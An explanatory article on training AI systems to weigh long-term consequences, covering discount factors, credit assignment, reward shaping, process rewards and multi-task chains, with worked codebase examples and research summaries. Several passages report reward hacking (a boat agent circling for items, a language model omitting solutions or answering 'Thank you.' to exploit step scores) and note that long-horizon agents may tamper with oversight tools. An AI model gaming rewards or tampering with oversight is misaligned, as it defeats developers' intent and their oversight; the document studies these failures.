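# Training AI systems to weigh long-term consequences

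## How a training reward treats the future

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Developers have long used it to teach machines to play games, and since about 2022 they have used it on a large scale to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and write software. An effect that arrives after the procedure stops counting rewards, or that no reward records, does not affect training, however large it is. Training can therefore undervalue work whose benefits build up slowly and favor shortcuts that make later work harder.

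### Basic terms

The rule by which a system chooses its next action is its *policy*. Here the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards before it updates the policy, such as one game of chess or one answer from a chatbot. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Designers often count later rewards for less, by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 with the symbol γ (gamma), once for every step it lies in the future. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on up to rₙ, the discounted return G from the first step is

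G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

With a discount factor (γ) of 1, every reward counts in full. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of its full value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, which is one form of what researchers call myopic training. One reason for discounting is that the sum of rewards can grow without limit when an activity has no natural end, and a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite.

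The *horizon* is how many steps ahead training lets rewards influence a decision. Rewards after the episode ends have no influence, and discounting gives rewards less influence the further ahead they are.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The model is the policy, each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for instance for a correct final answer. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so the final reward counts in full for every token, and a lower setting would mainly favor shorter responses. Discounting therefore explains little of what a language model neglects in this standard setup. More of the neglect comes from ending the episode with the response, because the return then excludes whatever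 the user has to do afterward.

A *value function* connects late rewards to early decisions by giving the expected return from a given state onward, assuming that the system keeps following its current policy. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary training objective as the sum of the immediate reward for an action and the expected value of the state it leads to. Training can therefore favor an action that brings little immediate reward if it leads to a state with a high expected value. Many methods for language models use the return from sampled episodes instead of estimating value. Both approaches count rewards only up to the end of the episode.

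### Path dependence and compound effects

Looking ahead matters because of *path dependence*, where a system's earlier actions affect what it can achieve later. If each action affected only its own reward, looking ahead would be pointless. The term comes from the social sciences, and Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that it has become a trendy way to say that history matters. He distinguishes several ideas that this loose usage combines. In one, which he calls state dependence, the present state contains all the relevant information about the past, so nobody needs to know how the process got there. Reinforcement learning normally assumes something very similar. This assumption is often reasonable for software because much of what an earlier shortcut did remains in the code, though an agent that reads only some of the files will miss part of it.

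Page also distinguishes between a past that changes particular outcomes and one that changes where a process settles in the long run. For example, a messy function that somebody rewrites next month does damage for a month, while a file format in which thousands of customers have stored their data may do damage permanently.

A *compound effect* is a benefit or cost that grows because later work builds on earlier work. Economists use a related term, increasing returns, for cases where an action brings greater benefits the more often people take it. Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. A simple constraint is enough to create path dependence without any compounding, because money spent on one project is not available for the next. Conversations with language models are also path-dependent. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn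 exchanges, ties the quality of a turn both to how helpful it is at that point and to how it shapes later turns.

### Five software tasks

In an invented example, an agent that writes and changes code on its own gets five tasks in a row in the same codebase. On the first task, it can apply a quick patch or make a careful fix. The patch earns a reward of 10 but makes every later task harder, so the agent then earns 6, 5, 4 and 3. The careful fix earns only 7 because it takes longer, but the agent then earns 8 on each later task. Programmers call the extra work that a quick solution adds to later changes *technical debt*.

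| Task | Reward after patch | Running total | Reward after careful fix | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 21 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 31 |
| 5 | 3 | 28 | 8 | 39 |

The patch scores higher if the episode ends after one task (10 to 7) or two (16 to 15). It scores lower if the episode runs longer, by 21 to 23 after three tasks and 28 to 39 after all five. An agent trained only on one-task or two-task episodes will therefore learn to patch, even if the learning algorithm works correctly.

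The patch earns 2 points less than the careful fix on the second task and 5 less on the fifth. This widening gap is the compound effect. If every later reward after the patch had stayed at 6, the totals would be 34 for the patch and 39 for the careful fix, which would still show path dependence but no compounding. A value function makes the same information available at the first decision. With no discounting, the codebase is worth 18 points after the patch and 32 after the careful fix, so the comparison is between 10 + 18 and 7 + 32.

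Discounting can reverse the result even when the episode covers all five tasks. The patch gains 3 points at the start and loses 2, 3, 4 and 5 afterwards, so it wins only if

3 > 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

which holds when γ is below about 0.54. At γ = 0.5 the patch has a discounted return of 14.9 against 14.5 for the careful fix; at γ = 0.9 it loses by 24.3 to 31.8. The length of the episode matters here too. If training counts only three tasks, the careful fix needs a discount factor above about 0.72, and if training counts only two, no discount factor can save it.

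Designers rarely use a discount factor as low as the 0.54 threshold, but each step in the example is a whole task. If a task took the agent 100 actions and training discounted every action, a factor of about 0.994 per action would make the patch and the careful fix equal in discounted reward.

*ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training language-model agents over several turns, describes the same pattern in practice. Policies trained on single turns often fail to learn good actions that look inferior when the agent takes them and help only later.

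### Why a reward misses a later cost

The reward can miss the cost of the patch because the episode ends first, because discounting shrinks the cost, or because nobody measures it.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observe in *CollabLLM* that the established methods of training language models on human preferences mostly reward single responses, leaving out the effect on the rest of the conversation. A model trained this way tends to answer an unclear request straight away, even when asking the user a question would have saved several rounds of correction. In their example, a user wants an engaging article, and the model can earn a good reward for an introduction and another for a conclusion even if the two don't fit together.

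While training OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 0.998, a future reward lost half its weight for every 46 seconds of delay; at 0.9997, it took five minutes. A match lasts around 45 minutes, or nine of the longer half-lives, so even after the change, a reward at the very end counted only about a five-hundredth as much in the opening moves as an immediate one.

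A different problem arises when the reward doesn't measure the long-term harm. Suppose the rewards for later tasks depend only on whether the code passes its tests, and the agent gets the tests to pass on the patched codebase too, but leaves code that takes human engineers twice as long to read. Each later task then earns 8 whichever way the agent began, so the patch leads by 10 to 7 after one task, by 42 to 39 after five, and by the same 3 points after five hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which a reward reduces many qualities to one number and quite different behaviors receive the same score. The paper counts automatic checks such as unit tests among these rewards, since they are objective but narrow.

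Longer episodes include consequences that would otherwise come after the episode ends, and a discount factor closer to 1 keeps later rewards from shrinking as much. Neither helps with a harm that nobody measures, because none of the rewards reflects it. A longer horizon may even leave more harms unmeasured. Farquhar and colleagues point out that long tasks make oversight harder because the agent has more decisions open to it, can reach states that humans know less well, and may get the chance to tamper with the tools used to oversee it.

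### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the outcome they want. For example, test results can be a proxy for good software, and user ratings for helpful answers. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly without finishing the race.

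*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart made a narrower point about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once authorities used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar form. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens in training. Early on, a higher proxy reward goes with better work. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality.

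Most attempts to make a reward cover long-term effects add something to the reward. Yang and colleagues note that every such addition gives the policy another thing to exploit.

### Ways of bringing the future into a reward

The most direct remedy is to wait for the outcome. In the example, the agent would receive its reward for the first task only after finishing the fifth. The reward would then reflect what happened, at least as far as anyone recorded it. But it would come late and would also depend on the other four tasks, so the training procedure would have to determine how much the first decision mattered, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

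Designers who cannot wait for later consequences can simulate them, as Wu and colleagues do for conversations. For each response, their method samples possible continuations, with a second language model playing the user, and scores the whole conversation for success at the task, brevity and engagement. The expected score becomes the reward for the response. They tried it on a small model with eight billion parameters. One variant answered 16.5 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems correctly, compared with 12.5 percent for the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and writing time 10.4 percent lower than with models that lacked this training. The paper's largest figure, a 46.3 percent gain in "interactivity," deserves less weight, because a language model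 scored it and the training reward already included a similar score. Looking further ahead generally helped, though the windows tested were only one to three turns long. For the software agent, the equivalent would be to run some plausible later tasks on a copy of the patched code.

A designer who doesn't know which tasks are coming can penalize lost options by deducting reward when an action reduces what anyone can still achieve afterwards. A patch that makes three neighboring functions impossible to change safely would be penalized immediately, even if no later task touches them. The loss is measured against a *baseline*, which is a chosen state or course of events, and the choice can greatly affect the penalty.

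A stand-in that can be measured today and usually goes with long-term benefit is easier to measure than the benefit itself. For code, this might be the amount of duplication or the number of files a change touches. The stand-in has to keep tracking the benefit while the system is trained to optimize it, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it will.

Finally, the designer can ask an overseer, human or AI, to judge how useful an action will be before anyone sees its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues build their method on such judgments and report that even noisy ones can work well. This may be because a rough estimate can be enough to change which action scores higher. In the five-task example, the patch loses 14 points on later tasks, but an engineer who only vaguely expected trouble and deducted 4 points would tip the choice toward the careful fix. But the agent gains only the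 foresight its overseer has, so it will pass over a strategy that is excellent for reasons the overseer cannot see.

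## Assigning credit for effects that appear late

Credit assignment is hard because the effect of an early choice is mixed with many other causes of variation in later rewards, such as the difficulty of the later tasks.

### Why delay makes learning slow

Suppose an agent's first choice changes the later rewards by 1 point in total, and the reward on each later task also varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other tasks. The training procedure runs n trials that begin with one option and n that begin with the other, then compares the averages. If it counts k later tasks, the random variation in a single trial has a variance of 25k, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(50k/n). The effect reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when

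n = 200k

That means 200 trials per option if the procedure counts one later task and 4,000 if it counts twenty. The other nineteen tasks add noise but no information. Even 4,000 trials give only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because the measured effect is as likely to fall below 1 point as above it.

Effects that spread over many tasks are much easier to find. If the first choice lowered the score on each of the twenty tasks by 1 point, the total effect would be 20 points, and about ten trials per option would be enough to detect it. Long episodes therefore work better for compound effects than for a single late consequence of an early choice.

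### Learned value functions

The simplest way to estimate an action's value is the Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns that followed the action. It has the noise problem described above. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models assigns credit this way, so every token in a response usually gets the same return, including tokens that made no difference.

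*Temporal-difference learning* replaces the rest of the episode with a prediction. After each action, the agent compares its value estimate V for the old state with the reward it received plus its estimate for the new state:

δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

It then moves the old estimate a little in the direction of δ. Once V is accurate, the agent can judge a patch immediately after making it, because V already averages over the noise of earlier episodes that passed through similar states.

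Learning V is the hard part. In the simplest version, information about a late reward moves back one step per update, so the estimate for the last task changes first, then the one before it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. With the Monte Carlo method, the number of estimates that one delayed reward makes noisier can also grow exponentially.

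Many algorithms compromise by adding up the δ values from later steps, multiplying each by a factor λ (lambda) for every step of delay. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, a δ value 20 steps later counts for 12 percent of its size, and one 50 steps later for half a percent. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that this uses closeness in time to judge relevance, although the action just before a reward may have had nothing to do with it. They add that value estimates go wrong when the agent cannot tell apart states that have different values. For example, a software agent that reads only some of the files may see a clean codebase and a patched one as the same state, and will then give both the average of their values.

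### Redistributing the return

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward to the point in the episode where the outcome became predictable. A neural network with a memory learns from finished episodes to predict the total return at every step. The new reward for each step is the change in that prediction. A correction at the end makes up for any prediction error, so the new rewards in each episode add up to the original return, and the best policy stays the same.

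In the five-task example, a perfect predictor would forecast 28 points after the patch and 39 after the careful fix. The first choice would receive the whole amount, and the later tasks would receive zero because they don't change the forecast. The agent could then learn the value of its first choice by averaging immediate rewards.

The predictor can also account for noise when it can identify the cause. In the paper's example, a business repairs and sells watches, and its delivery costs depend on the weather. A network trained on enough deliveries can attribute the extra cost to a storm, so the owner no longer mistakes it for a cost of repairing a particular brand.

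Because a patch leaves traces in the code, a predictor could infer the low return from the messy codebase at task four and never attribute it to the decision at task one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full states.

The researchers tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks and on 52 Atari games. In one of the artificial tasks, an agent can run from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or first go to defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned this task faster than every alternative, and its lead grew with the delay. The Atari results are weaker. RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 games and slower on 20, and it finished with the higher score on 29 and the lower on 23, a split that chance alone would often produce. It did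 considerably better on four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, though they ran each game with only three random seeds. They also warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

A much simpler method related to RUDDER gives every step an equal share of the return, according to the survey of later methods in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). This removes the delay but does not separate the steps that mattered from the rest.

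### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards along the way to guide learning. Careless additions can change what the best policy is, as with the racing boat that circled to collect items. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. It could come from a value function, a rule of thumb or an overseer's judgment. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

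F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from s₀ to sₙ, the extra rewards, discounted like any others, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect that number, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same holds from any later state onward. Without discounting, a boat whose potential depended only on its position on the course would gain nothing from circling, since each lap would return it to its starting potential.

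With γ = 1 and the true remaining rewards as potentials, the codebase in the five software tasks is worth 39 at the start, 18 after the patch and 32 after the careful fix. The table shows the shaped rewards and what happens if the designer overrates the patched codebase at 30.

| Task | Patch, rated 18 | Patch, overrated at 30 | Careful fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 18 − 39 = −11 | 10 + 30 − 39 = +1 | 7 + 32 − 39 = 0 |
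| 2 | 6 + 12 − 18 = 0 | 6 + 12 − 30 = −12 | 8 + 24 − 32 = 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Total | −11 | −11 | 0 |

With accurate potentials, the first choice scores −11 for the patch and 0 for the careful fix, so the whole difference between 28 and 39 appears immediately. With the overrated potential, the patch scores +1, and a learner that looks only at the next reward will choose it. A learner that adds up the full episode will still choose the careful fix, because the error comes back as a penalty of 12 on the second task. In this example, the designer would have to overrate the patched codebase by more than 11 points to mislead the one-step learner.

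Shaping doesn't change which policy scores best, even when that policy is a bad one. If training ends each episode after two tasks and sets the final potential to zero, the patch still beats the careful fix by 1 point, as it did without shaping. The designer could instead keep the potential of the codebase at the cutoff, which would be 12 after the patch and 24 after the careful fix. The totals before subtracting the starting potential would then be 28 and 39, so the careful fix would win. But shaping would no longer be guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and an agent that found a way to make the codebase look more promising than it is would keep the extra reward.

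Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that learning with shaping can still be exponentially slow, because shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place. In one of their tests, the best opening moves lose 50 points immediately and gain 150 points eighteen steps later, while every other opening gains 50 points immediately. RUDDER learned this far faster than three versions of shaping, even though the researchers built the shaping potentials from RUDDER's redistributed rewards. Their objection holds for rough potentials. Exact potentials leave nothing to pass back to earlier steps, as the table shows, but a designer who had them would already know which choice was best.

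### Adding up step scores

Designers of language models often add a different kind of intermediate reward, which comes from a *process reward model*. This network scores each step of a written solution, for example on whether a line of algebra is correct. Unlike differences in potential, these scores do not cancel when added up, so every extra step with a good score raises the total.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on mathematics problems with a score for each step, and identified adding up those scores as the main cause of reward hacking. Their model learned to open with general thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, which risked a low score. They propose setting a step's value to the lowest score from that step onward, except that steps after the worst one get a value of zero.

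In an invented example, a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, and the third contains the mistake. Under the usual sum, the steps receive 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, so training rewards the first two steps of a failed solution. Under the minimum, they receive −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Adding another opening step with a score of 0.9 would raise the whole solution's sum to 2.2 but leave the minimum at −0.6.

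In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, training on sums collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. Training on minimums stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent from training on verified final answers. On one of the benchmarks, training on minimums needed roughly 30 percent as many steps as training on verified answers to reach the same accuracy.

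The minimum delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives these answers a high score even though no solution follows. The reported averages come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include this decline.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised the average benchmark score to 53.3 percent. But the whole gain over process scores alone came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. The combination also beat process scores alone by 2 to 3 points on two other base models. However, in a run that gave the process scores double weight, the model started producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed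 within five updates.

The minimum works well for a chain of reasoning, where one error can ruin everything after it, but poorly for investment. In the five-task example, it happens to pick the careful fix, whose lowest reward is 7, over the patch, whose lowest is 3. But a thorough redesign that earned 2 on the first task and 12 on each of the other four would rank last because of that 2, even though its total of 50 points is far higher than that of either option.

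### Hindsight credit assignment

Value functions estimate what an action will lead to. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a second network on finished episodes to estimate how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action, given what happened afterward. They divide this *hindsight probability*, h, by π, the probability that the policy takes the action in the first place.

Suppose an agent patches half the time, and that 80 percent of the episodes in which the third task went badly had begun with a patch. The ratio for the patch is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and for the careful fix it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the first choice had no bearing on the third task, both ratios would be 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of the outcome after the action divided by its probability overall. The value of action a in state s is then

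Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[γ(h₁/π)r₁ + γ²(h₂/π)r₂ + …]

where E is the average over episodes, r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards, and each h is the hindsight probability of a given the state in which that reward arrived. The average covers all episodes, including those in which the agent did something else. An episode that began with a careful fix therefore also improves the estimate for the patch. To compare an action with the policy's average, the method uses the ratio minus 1, so rewards that the action did not influence drop out completely. The noise from the nineteen irrelevant tasks would disappear, provided the hindsight probabilities are right.

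The method reduces to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that came after it, when later states reveal what the agent did. For example, the codebase at task four shows whether the agent added the patch. The hindsight probability is then 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the other, whether or not the patch affected the reward at task four. Meulemans and colleagues identified this problem in 2023 and proposed COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), which computes the hindsight probability from the later reward instead of the whole state. A reward of 4 contains less information about the past than a whole codebase does, and most of what it leaves out is irrelevant. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which compares credit-assignment methods on a list of desirable properties, reports that COCOA gives zero credit to actions that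 had no effect. It also reports that COCOA doesn't guarantee some credit for every action that did have an effect, and that its credits need not add up to the return.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found a further weakness in COCOA, which applies hindsight only to later rewards. It handles the immediate reward as REINFORCE does, so a noisy immediate reward swamps the contribution of later rewards even if the hindsight probabilities are perfect. Their version, R-HCA, applies hindsight to the immediate reward as well.

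One of their tests uses the same numbers as the calculation at the start of this section: two actions, a 1-point difference in average reward and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time and receives a reward of 4. COCOA pushes the policy by 2 units toward whichever action it took. But a reward of 4 is only slightly more likely after the better action, whose hindsight probability is about 54 percent, so R-HCA pushes by about 0.16 units toward the better action, whichever one the agent took. Over 1,000 samples, the variance of these pushes was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA.

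That comparison favors the method, because perfect hindsight probabilities already contain the 1-point difference. A real agent has to learn these probabilities from the same noisy rewards, so the test does not show that it could learn with fewer than 200 trials per option.

The experiments with learned probabilities are more informative. In one, only the first of about fifty actions matters, and it changes the final reward by 0.04 points, while every step before the end adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that compared whole returns would need around 2,500 episodes per option for the difference to reach two standard errors. R-HCA learned faster than COCOA and *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy together with a value function. The task favors R-HCA, because the final reward takes values that the noise never does, and the network can easily learn which rewards to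 ignore.

In another experiment, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes early and the agent receives meaningless rewards until the fruit lands. With strong noise and a paddle that froze after 4 of 39 steps, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely and R-HCA did well. With weaker noise, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every delay. It also did far better on a simulated moon landing, where useful rewards follow each action closely and depend on several things at once. Hindsight therefore seems worth using mainly when a long delay is combined with heavy noise. But the agent must keep relearning the hindsight probabilities, because they change with the policy.

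Several 2026 methods for language-model agents have a language model review a finished run and judge which turns mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cautions that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from contribution. One of these methods, C3, scores a turn by replacing it with a default action and estimating how the run would have gone. The score therefore depends on which default is chosen. In the five-task example, the patch scores −11 if the default is the careful fix, and +8 if the default is an even worse patch that would have earned 20 points in total.

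### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

A coding agent may take a hundred or more turns before anyone can run the tests on its work. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to predict the test result from the first part of the run. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), scores a group of unfinished attempts at the same task. A language model writes weighted criteria for that task and stage, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. A judge, also a language model, scores every attempt on each criterion and must cite evidence from the run. The weighted average of these scores is the early reward. To pick the best attempt, the reward only has to rank the attempts correctly, so it does not need to be an accurate probability of success.

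Early prediction can work because an agent's early choices shape the rest of the run. The researchers observed that agents often correct small errors, for example by opening a more relevant file, but rarely abandon a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug.

They first used CER to choose among eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The chosen attempt solved the issue 67.6 percent of the time for Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with 63.4 percent for the best earlier method, and 71.4 percent of the time for Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 69.4 percent. Random choice would have given 58.6 and 64.5 percent, and a perfect judge 76.2 and 78.6 percent, so CER closed about half of the gap between random choice and a perfect judge. These are the best results from four cutoff points. With a cutoff at 20 turns, CER still beat the earlier methods on Nemotron but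 fell slightly short of the best one on Qwen.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with CER as its reward. A stronger model wrote the criteria in advance by comparing past runs that had passed or failed the tests. During training, every run stopped after 40 turns and the agent received no test results. The model solved 51.6 percent of held-out issues, compared with 49.7 percent for the same model trained on complete runs with real test results, and it used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training. A control trained on the first 40 turns with real test results reached 49.8 percent, so the improvement seems to come from the reward itself. One likely reason is that tests often give every attempt in a group the same result, which leaves nothing to learn from. That happened in 34.3 percent of groups, while the judge found the attempts too similar to rank in only 9.9 percent.

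The lead of 1.9 points is uncertain. The published error margins include chance variation in testing the trained models but not variation between training runs, which could be just as large. The token savings also don't account for collecting and testing the past runs that the criteria are based on.

When two attempts had different test results, the judge preferred the one with the better results 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the disagreement is probably error by the judge, but some may reflect good work that the tests missed or later turns that the judge could not see.

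CER shortens the wait for a test result at the end of one task, but does little about problems that a solution causes in later tasks. Of the 1,891 criteria CER produced for the 500 issues, 48.2 percent concerned implementation and editing, 29 percent validation, and 22.5 percent exploration and diagnosis. Only 0.3 percent concerned anything else, so a quick patch that passes its tests would be penalized very little for making the next task harder.

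## Rewarding work that makes later tasks easier

Training can reward an agent for making later tasks easier only if the agent goes on to do those tasks. One way to arrange this is to give the agent a series of related tasks and let it carry something forward, such as notes, a tool it wrote or knowledge of its environment. Work that earns little reward on the first task can then raise the rewards on later ones.

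### Training over chains of tasks

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train language models on such chains with a method they call CoD. The agent attempts a task, writes a short note about the environment, and attempts the next task with that note in its prompt. It revises the note after each later task. The same model does the tasks and writes the notes.

Each task ends with its own reward, while writing a note brings only a small reward for correct formatting. A chain of forty tasks therefore has forty task rewards, and reward density stays the same as the chain grows. A single project as long as forty tasks, with one test at the end, would have one-fortieth of that density.

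Credit assignment remains a problem even with constant density, because noise from other later tasks can hide the benefit of a note that helps with only one.

CoD gives the work on each task the average reward from that task to the end of the chain. For task j in a chain of S tasks, the return is

Rⱼ = (rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

A note's return is the average of its formatting reward and the rewards of the tasks after it. The agent attempts each chain several times, and training reinforces whatever scored above the average for its position in the chain.

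Suppose an agent spends the first of four tasks trying out unfamiliar controls. It fails that task, but writes down what it learned and solves the other three. Its rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the first task has a return of 0.75, the average of the four. In another attempt, it solves the first task by luck, notes nothing useful and solves only one of the rest. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the return is 0.5, so training will favor the failed first task over the lucky one.

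Chen and colleagues also tried giving every part of the chain the total reward. That credits the last note with earlier successes, and they could not train the agent effectively this way on the game described next.

### What the agents learned to carry forward

In this game, the agent crosses a small grid with holes in it. It has four actions, each of which moves it in one direction, but it doesn't know which action goes with which direction, and the pairing changes from chain to chain. An agent with no notes and holes on three sides will fall into one on its first move three times out of four.

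The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on chains of four tasks. Its success rate rose from 18 to 45 percent on the first task and from 28 to 76 percent on the fourth, so the gap between the two grew from 10 to 31 percentage points. The wider gap is a better sign than the higher success rates that the model learned to use its experience, since playing better would raise both rates anyway.

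The model also improved on simulated computer-terminal tasks that it had not trained on. But it did no better on later tasks in a chain than on early ones, so the improvement probably did not come from using what it learned in one task on the next. The researchers suspect that the tasks had too little in common.

They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to infer equations from data, control noisy systems and find low-penalty routes across a grid with hidden penalties. The original model had done worse on the route-finding tasks with its own notes than without them. After training, the model clearly beat a newer model of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, and came close to the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max. The comparison favors the trained model because the tests came from the same three domains as its training, though with different settings and longer chains. The researchers also switched off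 extended reasoning in the smaller models and set it to low in Qwen3.8-Max.

Notes add nothing if an agent can earn the full reward on every task from scratch, and Chen and colleagues warn that CoD may then turn into ordinary training on separate tasks. The tasks also need to call for different actions. In a simplified model with two situations and two actions, policies that met one situation at least 70 percent of the time learned to favor that situation's best action in both. A software agent trained only on codebases where the same advice holds could learn the advice as a habit and ignore its notes.

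### Separate rewards for solving and note-taking

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao et al., 2026) also alternates between tasks and notes but divides the credit more strictly. Work on a task receives only that task's reward, and a note receives only the discounted rewards of later tasks. With a discount factor of 0.6 and chains of three tasks, the first note receives 0.6r₂ + 0.36r₃, where r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the second and third tasks.

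The four-billion-parameter model solved 85.9 percent of simulated household tasks (compared with 83.6 percent for the best competing method), 84.4 percent of online shopping tasks (compared with 77.3) and 54.6 percent of science tasks (compared with 46.1). On the household tasks, a control trained on the same chains without notes finished about 3 points behind in training reward, and a standard method trained on separate tasks finished more than 6 points behind. The notes therefore seem to account for about half of the model's lead over the standard method.

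The strict division keeps noise from later tasks out of the credit for solving the current one. It works as long as only notes pass from one task to the next, as in SkillRise. In the five software tasks, the codebase carries over too. Under SkillRise's rule, the quick patch would score 10 and the careful fix 7, so training would reinforce the patch. Under CoD's rule, which averages scores over the whole chain, the patch would score 5.6 and the careful fix 7.8, so training would reinforce the fix.

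### Later success and the difference made

Rewarding an agent for later success can give it too much credit, because some of that success would have happened anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) train an agent called SAGE on pairs of similar tasks and let it save short programs as skills. If the agent solves both tasks and uses a skill from the first in the second, it gets a bonus of 1 for each task, on top of the normal maximum reward of 1.

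The test groups similar tasks in threes. With the bonus, the agent solved all three in 60.7 percent of groups, compared with 55.4 percent when each task earned only its own reward. But when the researchers emptied the trained agent's skill library, the agent still solved 71.4 percent of individual tasks, compared with 72.0 percent with the library. The skills mainly saved work, cutting the average from 16.0 to 12.1 steps, and made success across a whole group more common. The agent could probably have solved many of the tasks on which it reused a skill without that skill, but it earns the bonus either way. An agent could also earn the bonus by saving a trivial function and calling it again in the next task.

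A *counterfactual reward* is based only on the difference that the earlier work made, which is the later result with that work minus the result without it. If an agent solves a task 75 percent of the time with a skill and 70 percent without it, the average reward for the skill is 0.05 instead of 0.75.

CoD partly does this by comparing attempts with each other. If every attempt succeeds on all the later tasks, no note gets extra credit. But CoD never compares a note with having no note, so if all the notes in a group are harmful, training reinforces the least harmful one.

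### CODESKILL

*CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares results with and without the earlier work. Its four-billion-parameter model reads records of a coding agent's past runs and writes skills, which are short texts with a condition for use and a list of instructions. One skill is for Java builds that fail because a package of test code is missing. Its instructions are to create the package and to avoid rerunning the build with tests skipped, since that often leaves the package missing.

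A larger model does the coding. It stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it, so only the skill or chance can change its results. The reward for writing a skill is

R = λR_Q + R_A × R_E

The execution reward, R_E, is the counterfactual part. The coding model attempts a task with the skill in its prompt, and an automatic check gives the result a score V between 0 and 1. R_E is V − b, where the baseline b is the average score from four earlier runs on the same task without any skill. R_E is negative if the coding model does worse with the skill.

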